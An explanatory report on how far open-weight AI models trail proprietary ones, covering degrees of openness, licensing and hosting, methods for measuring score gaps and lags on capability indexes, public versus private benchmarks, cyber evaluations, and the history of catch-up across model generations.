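# Open-weight and proprietary AI models: the capability gap in production use and the question of a tipping point in adoption

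## What open-weight models are and what "close to matching" can mean

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. These parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that a developer adjusts during training until the model produces useful output. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, may have from under a billion weights to nearly three trillion. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so customers can use the model only through the developer's own products or authorised services. OpenAI's GPT-6 models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are closed.

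Closed models have stayed ahead in capability, but in 2026 open-weight models took on a fast-growing share of the work that businesses give to AI. *Open-weight models*, an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes open models as "getting closer to matching the most capable proprietary systems". Company announcements and the trade press often use similar phrases, which do not all mean the same thing.

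### Degrees of openness

People often call these models "open source", which overstates how open they are. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has helped build several open models, distinguishes the terms in *Open Language Models* (2026), a guest lecture at Harvard. He uses "open weights" to mean only that anyone can download and run the trained weights. An open-source release also includes the training data and code, so that others can replicate, modify or study the model. OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, is open source by this definition. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between, because Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of their training data.

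The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has written a separate Open Source AI Definition that covers data and code. In August 2026, Mozilla compared sixteen notable open releases with the Initiative's requirements. It reported in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that none of them includes the data recipe, an account of what the developer trained the model on and how it prepared that material. So none of them is open source in the full sense, even if their weights are freely available.

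The missing training recipe may matter little to a company that wants to put a model into a product, because the weights are enough to run the model, adapt it and move it from one supplier to another. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* acknowledges this immediate value but argues that weights alone leave users unable to fully audit, improve or secure a system, and that the original developer's choices become everyone else's defaults. The missing data also affects comparisons between models, because outsiders cannot rule out that a model was trained on the questions in a public test.

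Open-weight models differ in their licences. DeepSeek publishes its models under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell them. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open have custom licences, which require a company that sells access to either model to get a separate agreement once it passes a $20 million threshold. Lambert does not count such licences as open source, but the models are still open-weight because anyone can download them.

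### How firms run a model

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and suppliers usually charge by the million tokens. Most firms use a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to a model on someone else's computers and receive answers. For example, Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, lists DeepSeek's off-peak API prices as $0.15 per million tokens of fresh input and $0.60 per million tokens of output.

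The developer of a closed model decides who may offer that API. With an open-weight model, any company with suitable computers can load the weights and sell access if the licence permits, which is called third-party hosting. A firm can also self-host, which means running the model on hardware it owns or rents. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that customers can call Amazon's new Ergo model through the company's Bedrock cloud service, or download the weights from Hugging Face, the main public library of open models, and run the model themselves.

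Self-hosting a large open-weight model can be simple to set up, but it requires a lot of hardware. The model card for V4.1-Flash, the page on which DeepSeek publishes the weights, includes a single command that starts a server. But the model has 552 billion parameters, which at eight bits each would take up roughly 550 gigabytes of memory. It uses only 8 billion of them to read a token and 16 billion to write one, which reduces the computation, but all of them must stay in memory. A model with 27 billion parameters needs about a twentieth of the space.

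A firm that hosts its own model can decide when to replace it. When DeepSeek (2026) launched V4.1-Flash in September, it announced that from 14 September its API would send every request for the older V4-Pro to the new model. API customers who requested V4-Pro would then get answers from V4.1-Flash, while a firm running its own copy of V4-Pro would be unaffected.

A firm that has the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the firm's own examples so that it does one kind of work better or follows a house style.

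Much of the demand now comes from agents, which are programs that call a model repeatedly, let it use tools such as a search engine or a code editor, and feed the results back until the task is finished. Because each call may repeat the instructions and the history so far, agents use far more tokens than a person chatting does. Franzen points out that they may read much more old text than new, which is why DeepSeek's price for input it has already stored, $0.003 per million tokens off-peak, attracted attention.

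A gateway sits between customers and models. The best-known one, OpenRouter, connects users with hundreds of models from dozens of providers through a single interface (Gillin, 2026, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*). Gateways make it easy to send each request to whichever model suits its difficulty and price, which is called routing. They can also count which models their customers choose, and many published usage figures come from them. Those figures leave out models that firms run on their own machines.

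### Who makes them

Meta's LLaMA, released in February 2023, is the first entry on Lambert's timeline of important open-weight models. By 2026 Chinese companies had taken the lead, and every entry from January to August of that year is from Z.ai or Moonshot AI.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is currently the strongest open-weight model. Raschka (2026) ranked it first in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* on 3 December. Moonshot began selling access to it on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November, so for twelve days customers could use it only as they would a closed model. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.3 on 4 September, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a catalogue of open models. In October, Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 the best open-weight model at cybersecurity tasks. DeepSeek followed its September launch with an updated V4.1-Flash on 17 October (TechNode,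 *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities*, 2026).

Alibaba's Qwen family spans many sizes and is very popular with developers. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's autumn report, reports that developers have built more than 170,000 derivatives on Qwen models and that the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 gained popularity faster after its August release than any earlier model on the platform. MiniMax and Xiaomi also publish large models.

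American companies have returned to open-weight models this autumn. Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October, announcing it in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The title's claim is already out of date, because Amazon (2026) released Ergo on 1 December and Raschka ranks it first among American open-weight models. The other large American contributors are Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab, which makes the Inkling models. In Europe, Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

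These companies are hard to classify as open or proprietary, or by nationality. Meta offers Muse Spark Open as an open-weight model but keeps its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Most of the American open models above 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to Hugging Face figures in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

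### Three questions in one phrase

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* states that the model "matches or approaches the strongest proprietary models". Dheeraj Pandey, chief executive of the business software company DevRev, told Gillin that his company gets almost the same accuracy on enterprise tasks from open-weight models as from frontier ones. Gillin also reports that open-weight models' share of tokens passing through the cloud company Vercel's gateway rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. These statements answer different questions, so they are not evidence for a single proposition.

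Moonshot's claim is about whether the best open-weight model equals the best closed one, so it compares the open frontier with the closed frontier. Each frontier is the highest capability that any released model of that kind has reached at a given date. The distance between them is commonly expressed as a score gap or a lag. The score gap is the difference in points on the same test, or on an index that combines several tests. The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open-weight model reaching it. On the index that Raschka uses, the score gap on 3 December was 31 points, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 337, and the lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out.

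Such comparisons go stale quickly. On the day Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher in the testing firm Artificial Analysis's rankings. Opus had 58 points, Kimi had 55, and Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had 53 each. Six weeks later, Anthropic had a stronger model on the market.

Pandey's remark is about whether an open-weight model is good enough for a given task in production, which means in a product or business process on which people rely, as opposed to a trial. For any such task a firm has a required quality, the lowest success rate at which it will use a model at all. If two models both clear it, their ranking at the frontier may be of no interest to the firm. By the same token, near-equal results on routine work tell us little about the frontier, since a task that both models find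 easy cannot separate them. (DevRev created the benchmark in question, and it sells software to the same kind of customer, so the result needs support from elsewhere.)

The Vercel figure measures whether firms actually use open-weight models, which depends on price, law, habit and available staff as well as quality. The figure also depends on whether use is counted by token share, the fraction of all tokens that open-weight models process, or by spend share, the fraction of spending that goes to them. The Open Source Initiative, drawing on Mozilla's first edition, puts open models at 20% of tokens and 4% of revenue.

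Whether Kimi K3.1 Pro matches proprietary models depends on the test. In the results that Amazon published alongside Ergo, Kimi solves 77.9% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a software engineering test, on the first attempt, compared with 75.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 71.3% for Opus 5.5. On a set of engineering tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which Amazon keeps out of its training data, Kimi solves 58.6% and Opus 5.5 solves 85.3%. A software company whose work resembles DeepSWE could reasonably treat Kimi as good enough, even though it trails on the broader index. If the company's work were more like Amazon's, Kimi would fail on about four tasks in ten and Opus 5.5 on about one in seven.

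Amazon has a product to promote, and Ergo beats Kimi on the internal tasks, which is a reason for some caution about Kimi's score there. But Kimi also trails on the public test FrontierSWE v2, where it scores 29.3 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 69.9.

A company that finds Kimi good enough may still not use it. In a survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla attributes the gap to the tools for deploying open models, not to the models' capability.

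Observers interpret this differently. Mozilla holds that open models have caught up on capability and price. Lambert sees them as always catching up, and when summarizing his own work in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (2026), he describes them as a complement to strong closed models. Vercel's analysts see the market dividing by task. 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* reports their June data as showing that open models are taking on the heavy bulk workloads while closed models are becoming limited to an expensive top tier.

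Some of this disagreement is about wording. Mozilla uses "caught up" to mean that the best open model was three index points behind the closed leader in September, at 60% of the price. It adds that the gap resets with every release cycle, which makes its claim hard to distinguish from the view that open models are always catching up. The division by task that Vercel describes could persist whether the gap is three points or thirty. The harder disagreement is over whether growth in the use of open-weight models will level off once they have absorbed the bulk work, or reinforce itself and continue well beyond that point, as talk of a tipping point implies.

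## How far behind the best open-weight models are

How widely open-weight models can be used beyond bulk work depends partly on how much better closed models are. Published estimates of the lag range from about two months to about ten. Some of this variation arises because the gap differs between kinds of work, but much of it comes from choices about what to count.

### Score gap and lag

The score gap is the vertical distance between two lines on a graph of scores over time, one showing the best closed-model score so far and the other the best open-weight score. The lag is the horizontal distance between them. Each line rises in steps because the best score changes only when a developer releases a better model.

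If C(t) is the best closed score available on day t, and O(t) is the best open-weight score, then:

- score gap on day t = C(t) − O(t)
- lag on day t = t − s, where s is the first day on which C(s) was at least O(t)

The gap in time and the gap in capability can give quite different impressions. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates both for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June 2026. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a level OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached only 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. Closed developers had gained about nine points in little more than three months, so even a short lag left GLM-5.2 well behind in capability.

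This backward-looking lag is the age of the closed model that today's best open-weight model equals. Many people who ask how far behind open models are want to know instead how long it will take an open-weight model to reach today's closed frontier. That forward-looking lag is u − t, where u is the first day on which O(u) is at least C(t). Nobody can calculate it yet for Claude Fable 5.2, because no open-weight model has reached its score.

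Averaging the forward-looking lags of older closed models would give too short a lag for recent months. The average can include only models that open-weight developers have already matched, so it leaves out the ones taking longest to match. The backward-looking lag avoids this bias because both of its dates are in the past, but it works as a forecast only if open-weight and closed models keep improving at the same pace. If closed developers speed up, the wait will be longer than the backward-looking lag.

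The lag also depends on which dates analysts use. Raschka matches Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi 52 days after that date and published the weights 64 days after it. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared. The lag grows by one day every day between releases, so an average over all the days in a period will be longer than an average of the lags on release days, even for the same models.

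### Many benchmarks on one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring the answers. No single benchmark can track progress among the most capable models for long, because its scores stop distinguishing models when they get almost everything wrong or almost everything right. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) addresses this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale.

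The ECI uses a form of item response theory, a technique from educational testing that makes it possible to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has an ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The predicted score of a model on a benchmark is:

1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with ability. A computer then searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. Two models can be compared even if they were not tested on the same benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

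ECI uses an arbitrary scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and every other score is relative to those two. A difference of eight ECI points is therefore not a difference of eight percentage points on any test.

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of three months since January 2023, with an average score gap of about 7 points. In May 2026, it repeated the analysis for the year so far and found an average lag of four months and an average score gap of 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

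That interval includes the October figure, so the two results are weak evidence that the gap grew. They are also difficult to compare because the whole index has to be refitted whenever new benchmark results come in, which changes older models' scores. As a result, a point in October was not quite the same size as a point in May. OpenAI's o3, for example, stood about six points below GPT-5 in the October table and less than three points below it in the May table, although neither model had changed.

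The lag depends on what counts as catching up. For its May estimate, Epoch AI took the highest-scoring open-weight model on each day from 1 January to 28 May and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To judge significance, its analysts drew random samples of the benchmark results, allowing repeats, and refitted the index to each sample. If the open-weight model scored higher than an older closed leader in at least 5% of these refits, they counted it as having plausibly caught up.

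This rule is generous to open-weight models. The noisier the scores are, the more closed models count as "not significantly better", and the shorter the lag becomes. Requiring the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher than the closed model's would have given an average lag of six months instead of four, which is closer to what most people mean when they say one model has reached another's level. The generous rule has some justification, because the scores are imprecise. The interval for Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model of that spring, runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which is wider than the average score gap.

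### One release worked through

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro three days later. The table gives their scores in the May edition of the index and in the edition Epoch AI used on 1 September.

| Model | Kind | Release | ECI, May | ECI, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | closed | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | closed | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 153.1 |
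| Kimi K2.6 | open-weight | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | 151.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | closed | 23 April 2026 | 159.4 | 161.7 |

The score gap on 23 April was just under 8 points in the May figures, in line with the average. The gap between the same two models on that date is almost 11 points in the September edition.

The first closed model to reach Kimi K2.6's score of 151.0 was Gemini 3 Pro. It came out 153 days before Kimi, so the lag at release was five months. The only earlier closed model in the full September table that comes close is GPT-5 Pro, from October 2025, which scores 150.3.

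Another way to estimate the lag is to divide the score gap by the frontier's rate of progress. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, appeared in September 2024. At that rate, the eight-point gap equals about seven months of progress (8 ÷ 14 = 0.57 years).

The seven-month figure is too long because it treats frontier progress as steady. Gemini 3 Pro's release took the frontier from below Kimi's level to almost two points above it in one day, but the calculation counts those two points as nearly seven weeks of progress. From Gemini 3 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro, the frontier rose 5.9 points, which is five months of progress at 14 points a year, and the two models did come out five months apart.

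The lag can fall to four months because the matching rule is generous. Kimi K2.6 is only two points below Gemini 3 Pro, so it very likely scores higher in at least one refit in twenty, which is enough to count as having plausibly caught up. The lag is then measured from the date a better model replaced Gemini 3 Pro at the top, which GPT-5.2 Pro did on 11 December 2025, a little over four months before Kimi K2.6 was released.

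A small error in a model's score can also change a lag measured on one release by months, because closed developers release new leaders a few months apart and the error can shift the match from one leader to another. If Kimi K2.6 had scored one point lower in the September table, GPT-5 would have been the first closed model to reach its level, and the lag would have been more than eight months instead of five.

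For the same reason, two indexes can differ widely on a single model. In the table below, one column shows lags calculated with the strict rule and the September edition of the ECI, and the other shows the lags that Raschka and yaroslavvb calculated from Artificial Analysis data.

| Open-weight model | Lag on the ECI | Lag on an Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 34 days, behind o1 | 130 days |
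| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 210 days, behind Gemini 3 Pro | about 103 days, behind GPT-5.4 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 133 days, behind GPT-5.4 Pro | 95 days |

The ECI figure for Kimi K3 measures the lag up to 16 July, when Moonshot launched the model. Raschka's figure runs to the later release of the weights, so the real disagreement is larger than the difference between the two figures. Neither index consistently shows a smaller gap for open-weight models. A claim that open models are "34 days behind" or "seven months behind" may rest on a single entry, which is much less reliable than an average over many releases.

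The best closed models have improved since September. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 had both reached 166, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which tied for first. Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model in the September table, scored 157.3. Comparing these scores overstates the current gap by an unknown amount, because it leaves out the open-weight models released in the autumn, including Kimi K3.1 Pro.

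### Public and private tests

The ECI covers only models with enough results on public benchmarks, and Epoch AI warns that this probably makes open-weight models look more capable than they are. A developer may accidentally train a model on a public test's questions, because copies are all over the web, or may keep adjusting the model until its score on that test goes up. Compared with closed models, open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, whose makers keep the questions secret, than on public ones.

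A comparison of 17 benchmarks, made after the releases of April 2026, measured how many months open-weight models trail closed ones. Nine benchmarks were public, such as the science test GPQA Diamond, and eight were private or partly private, such as the mathematics test FrontierMath. For each benchmark, the researchers set a series of thresholds, usually at every 5% of the maximum score, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model crossing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed them in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months.

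Few benchmarks had tested every important model, so the researchers excluded any threshold that an untested model would probably have crossed first. The AI model Claude Opus 4.7 made the initial judgements, and the researchers overruled some of them to include more data. About 110 data points remained.

On the public tests, open-weight models were four to six months behind. On the private ones they were eight to ten months behind.

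These lags are not directly comparable with those from the ECI. A strong new open-weight model may cross several thresholds at once, and closed models usually crossed the lower ones earliest. The method can count several of these crossings, although it counts each pair of models only once per benchmark. Kimi K2.5 produced a gap of about ten months on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, although it was less than ten months behind overall. The comparison between public and private tests is more robust because the researchers used the same method for both.

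One explanation is that developers of open-weight models train towards public tests or do not fully filter the test questions out of their training data. Developers of proprietary models can do this too, but the large ones have more business customers and more feedback from real use, so they may depend less on benchmark scores.

Poor hosting is another possible explanation, which the researchers raised themselves. Testers running a private test on a Chinese open-weight model may avoid the developer's own API because the company could keep the questions. Several organisations in the comparison therefore use third-party hosts that promise not to store data. Hosts sometimes set up a model badly, and subtle faults can lower its scores without anyone noticing. Closed models are less affected, and testers have less reason to avoid the developer's API for public tests, so poor hosting would make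 open-weight models look worse on private tests in particular.

Hosting faults probably explain some of the difference, but they would have to be large to explain all of it. The private lag is about four months longer than the public one. At the frontier's usual pace, four months is worth nearly five ECI points, more than half the average gap between the best closed and open-weight models. Faults that large would probably be noticed on eight tests run by several organisations.

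Other biases make the lag look too long. The first model to cross a threshold often does so partly by luck, and most benchmarks test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances at a lucky score. OpenAI had some access to FrontierMath, and the ARC tests had exposed questions to closed developers through their APIs. If this raised closed models' scores, those models would have crossed thresholds earlier than they otherwise would have.

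Open-weight models do not lag on every test. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it first on AutomationBench-AA, which tests business workflows in simulated versions of applications such as Gmail and Salesforce. The tasks come from a set that the software company Zapier keeps private.

On balance, the private results justify adding a few months to the headline figures when estimating how a model will perform on work its developer has never seen. Kimi K3.1 Pro trails Opus 5.5 by 27 percentage points on Amazon's internal engineering tasks, which fits the same pattern. The researchers speculate that the gap is still larger on real work, because even private tests mostly contain the kind of easily checked task that developers train for, but their data cannot test this.

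### Different kinds of work

Cybersecurity has the most detailed measurements of the gap. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the cyber skills of frontier models since 2023. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months AISI had measured for models from the first nine months of 2025.

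The lower figure comes from a set of 70 separate tasks in areas such as cryptography and reverse engineering. AISI sorts them into four levels: 18 tasks for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At every level, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which are both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which is five months older.

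The higher figure comes from simulated company networks, in which a model must plan and carry out a long series of steps on its own. One of these simulations has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI ran it ten times per model, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older. Sonnet 4.5 was not at the closed frontier even when it came out, so V4-Pro lagged the frontier by more than seven months on this test.

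AISI treats the network simulations as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. The results also do not show whether a model stopped because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it lost track of what it was doing in a long task. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so their true lag may be slightly shorter.

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

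In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cybersecurity version of the ECI. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on this index, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests and models, so this result does not show that the lag had grown since July.

AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 matched models from before those jumps. GLM-5.3's level corresponds to six to seven months before mid-October, which is also before GPT-5.5's release on 23 April. Open-weight models had therefore not caught up with GPT-5.5 in cyber capability by mid-October, so the forward-looking lag behind it is at least nearly six months, though its final length is not yet known.

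The lag is similar in visual reasoning. Epoch AI tests whether models can reason about IKEA furniture assembly, using 60 photos from three builds. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in the ten months before September 2026, and open-weight models trailed closed ones by about seven months. Three builds are a narrow basis for a general claim about vision, but the test covers a domain that text-based indexes largely miss.

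The gap has at times been much smaller on office work. In GDPval-AA, models produce files such as reports and spreadsheets, and judges compare the results in pairs to produce a chess-style rating. In July, Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3 a rating of 1,668, above Claude Opus 4.8 at 1,600 and GPT-5.5 at 1,494. Claude Fable 5, released five weeks before Kimi K3, stood at 1,760. GDPval-AA is public, so the caution about public tests applies here too.

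All these figures describe the largest open-weight models, which need a server full of expensive chips. Models small enough to run on an ordinary gaming graphics card lag further behind. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that they trail the frontier by up to a year.

### Models that nobody outside can use

Every lag in this section is measured between released models. Epoch AI notes that the leading closed developers do not always release their best systems, for safety, business or competitive reasons. For example, its table lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased, with no score. Raschka likewise cautions about his own figures that laboratories may have reached a given score with a private model well before the public one came out.

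A company choosing a model can use only what has been released, so comparing released models is right for that purpose. As a measure of how far ahead the closed laboratories are in research, the published lags are too short, because those laboratories hold finished models back before release. Open-weight developers also do this for a while, as Moonshot did with the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which partly offsets the difference.

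### The current Artificial Analysis scores

News reports about open-weight models most often quote the Intelligence Index. Its current version, 5.0.1, is a weighted average of nine tests. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each make up a quarter of the total. The most heavily weighted tests, at 15% each, include AA-Briefcase, in which a model works through a simulated multi-week business project, and FrontierCode 2.0, in which it edits open-source code.

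The firm replaces tests when they become too easy for models, and each change resets the scale. According to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, version 4.3.2, which was in use in October, had ten tests. Version 5.0.1 drops three of those, revises three others and adds two.

The scores below come from four dates in 2026. The April scores are from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), the June scores from yaroslavvb, the September scores from an Artificial Analysis announcement that The Code archived, and the October scores from Willison.

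| Month | Version | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | before 4.1 | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro, 54 | GPT-5.5, 60 | 6 |
| June | 4.1 | GLM-5.2, 51 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | 9 |
| September | 4.3 | GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, 44 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, 53 | 9 |
| October | 4.3.2 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 55 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 3 |

Each row is a fair comparison between the two kinds of model on one day. (Artificial Analysis still listed Kimi K3.1 Pro as proprietary in October, when customers could not yet download it.) Scores from different rows are not comparable. The best open-weight score appears to fall from 54 to 44 between April and September, even though better models had replaced Kimi K2.6.

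Kimi K3, for example, scored 57 in July and 44 in September, with no change to the model. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 55 in October. The September and October scores come from nearly identical versions of the index, 4.3 and 4.3.2, and on those Moonshot's new model was 11 points better than its old one. Comparing the October score with the July one would make the new model look slightly worse.

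The score gap between two unchanged models can also change when the scale is revised. Kimi K3 scored 57 in July, three points below Claude Fable 5's 60 in June. In version 4.3 they scored 44 and 50, which doubled the gap to six points. The three-point gap that Mozilla reported for September is probably on the older scale.

EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (4 December 2026) may contain the same error. It put Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46 to 47 on the Intelligence Index, 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models, but did not name the index version. A fall from 55 to 46 or 47 would fit the change to version 5. But the reported gap puts the best closed model at about 58, which is what Claude Opus 5.5 scored on version 4.3.2. The article may have subtracted a version 5 score from a version 4.3.2 score, in which case the result is not a valid measure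 of the gap.

Artificial Analysis has a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time. Its *AI Trends* describes the index as an estimate of general capability from item response theory, the same family of methods as the ECI, so it can place old and new models on a common scale. The index uses each model's best result at any effort setting, so a firm that runs a model at a cheaper setting may get less capability than its score indicates.

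On this index, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on 3 December, the most recent reliable scores for closed and open-weight models. On the same date, Raschka put Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, at 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Ergo was thus about six months behind the closed frontier, compared with about three months for the best Chinese open-weight model. A firm whose rules exclude Chinese models therefore faces about twice the lag.

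## How the gap has moved from release to release, and why

Open-weight developers have overtaken a leading closed model several times since 2023, but each time closed developers had already released something better. Analysts looking at the same releases disagree about whether the gap is closing, because some measure how long open-weight models take to match a particular closed model and others measure how far they trail the best closed model at the time.

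### Three periods of catching up

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a study from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, divides the history of language models into three periods. At the start of each, a closed developer makes a technical advance and jumps ahead. Other developers then work out the method, build it into their own models and catch up.

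The firm uses different benchmarks for each period because developers train towards a benchmark until it no longer separates their models. On each benchmark, it sets the period's best result to 100 and scales the others in proportion, so a model that gets 60% when the best gets 80% scores 75. A model's composite score is the unweighted average of these scaled results. Composite scores from different periods are not comparable because the tests and best results differ.

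In the early scaling period, from 2022 to 2024, the tests were school mathematics, short programming problems, trivia and multiple-choice questions. Meta's Llama 2 70B, the first open-weight model to approach the frontier, scored 39.9 in mid-2023, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. A year later, Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo with a score of 86. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 almost matched GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5. GPT-4o was easier to match because OpenAI had designed it to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4, with little gain in capability.

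The reasoning period began on 12 September 2024 with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. SemiAnalysis switched to harder tests, such as competition mathematics. DeepSeek-R1 came out four months later and was 12.1 points behind, a smaller opening gap than Llama 2's 35.8. An updated version, R1-0528, closed the gap in May 2025.

The tests for the agentic period, which began in November 2025, cover software engineering, web research and work in a computer terminal. The table shows how long open-weight models took to overtake the closed models that started each period. The first duration in the table starts in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers.

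| Period | Closed model | Open-weight model that passed it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | almost 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1-0528, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |
| Agentic | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each period, but three periods allow only two comparisons, which makes the trend weak. The result for the agentic period also depends on which closed model the catch-up time is measured from. They chose Opus 4.5 because most experts regard it as the first reliable agent, although GPT-5.2, released 17 days later, scored higher on their own tests. Open models took 6 months to pass GPT-5.2, about 30% less than the 8.5 months of the reasoning period.

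The choice of starting model matters just as much in the early scaling period. DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o about seven months after its release. If the gap is measured from GPT-4o, open-weight developers could already catch up that quickly at the end of 2024 and have become only slightly faster since.

Closed developers have also sped up. SemiAnalysis calculates that a new leading closed model appeared on average every 213 days in the early scaling period, 120 days in the reasoning period and 51 days in the agentic period. Dividing the catch-up times by these intervals gives an estimate of how many leading closed models were released while open-weight developers caught up: about 2.4 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, just over 2 for o1-preview and 2.9 for Opus 4.5. Open-weight developers now match a given closed model in fewer months, but closed developers release at least as many new ones in that time as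 before.

The composite also doesn't reliably predict which model people would choose. Kimi K3 scores higher on it than Claude Fable 5, yet SemiAnalysis's staff still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better products around the model, such as its coding tool Claude Code, and largely to the limits of benchmarks, especially public ones.

WeirdML, a test with private tasks, gave a different result for the reasoning period. Models write code for 19 unusual machine-learning problems. Each model gets five tries per run, and its score is the average of its best tries. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) reports that neither DeepSeek-R1 nor its May update matched o1-preview, and that no other open-weight model had done so 11 months after o1-preview's release. According to SemiAnalysis, open-weight models closed the same gap after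 8.5 months, so the two sources disagree because they use different tests, not because they define catching up differently.

### The distance to a moving frontier

In the comparison of 17 benchmarks described earlier, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and has grown since. The public and private tests showed the same pattern, although they had no benchmark in common. Some of the scores from 2023 and 2024 came from the developers themselves, so the early part of the curve is less reliable than the growth after R1.

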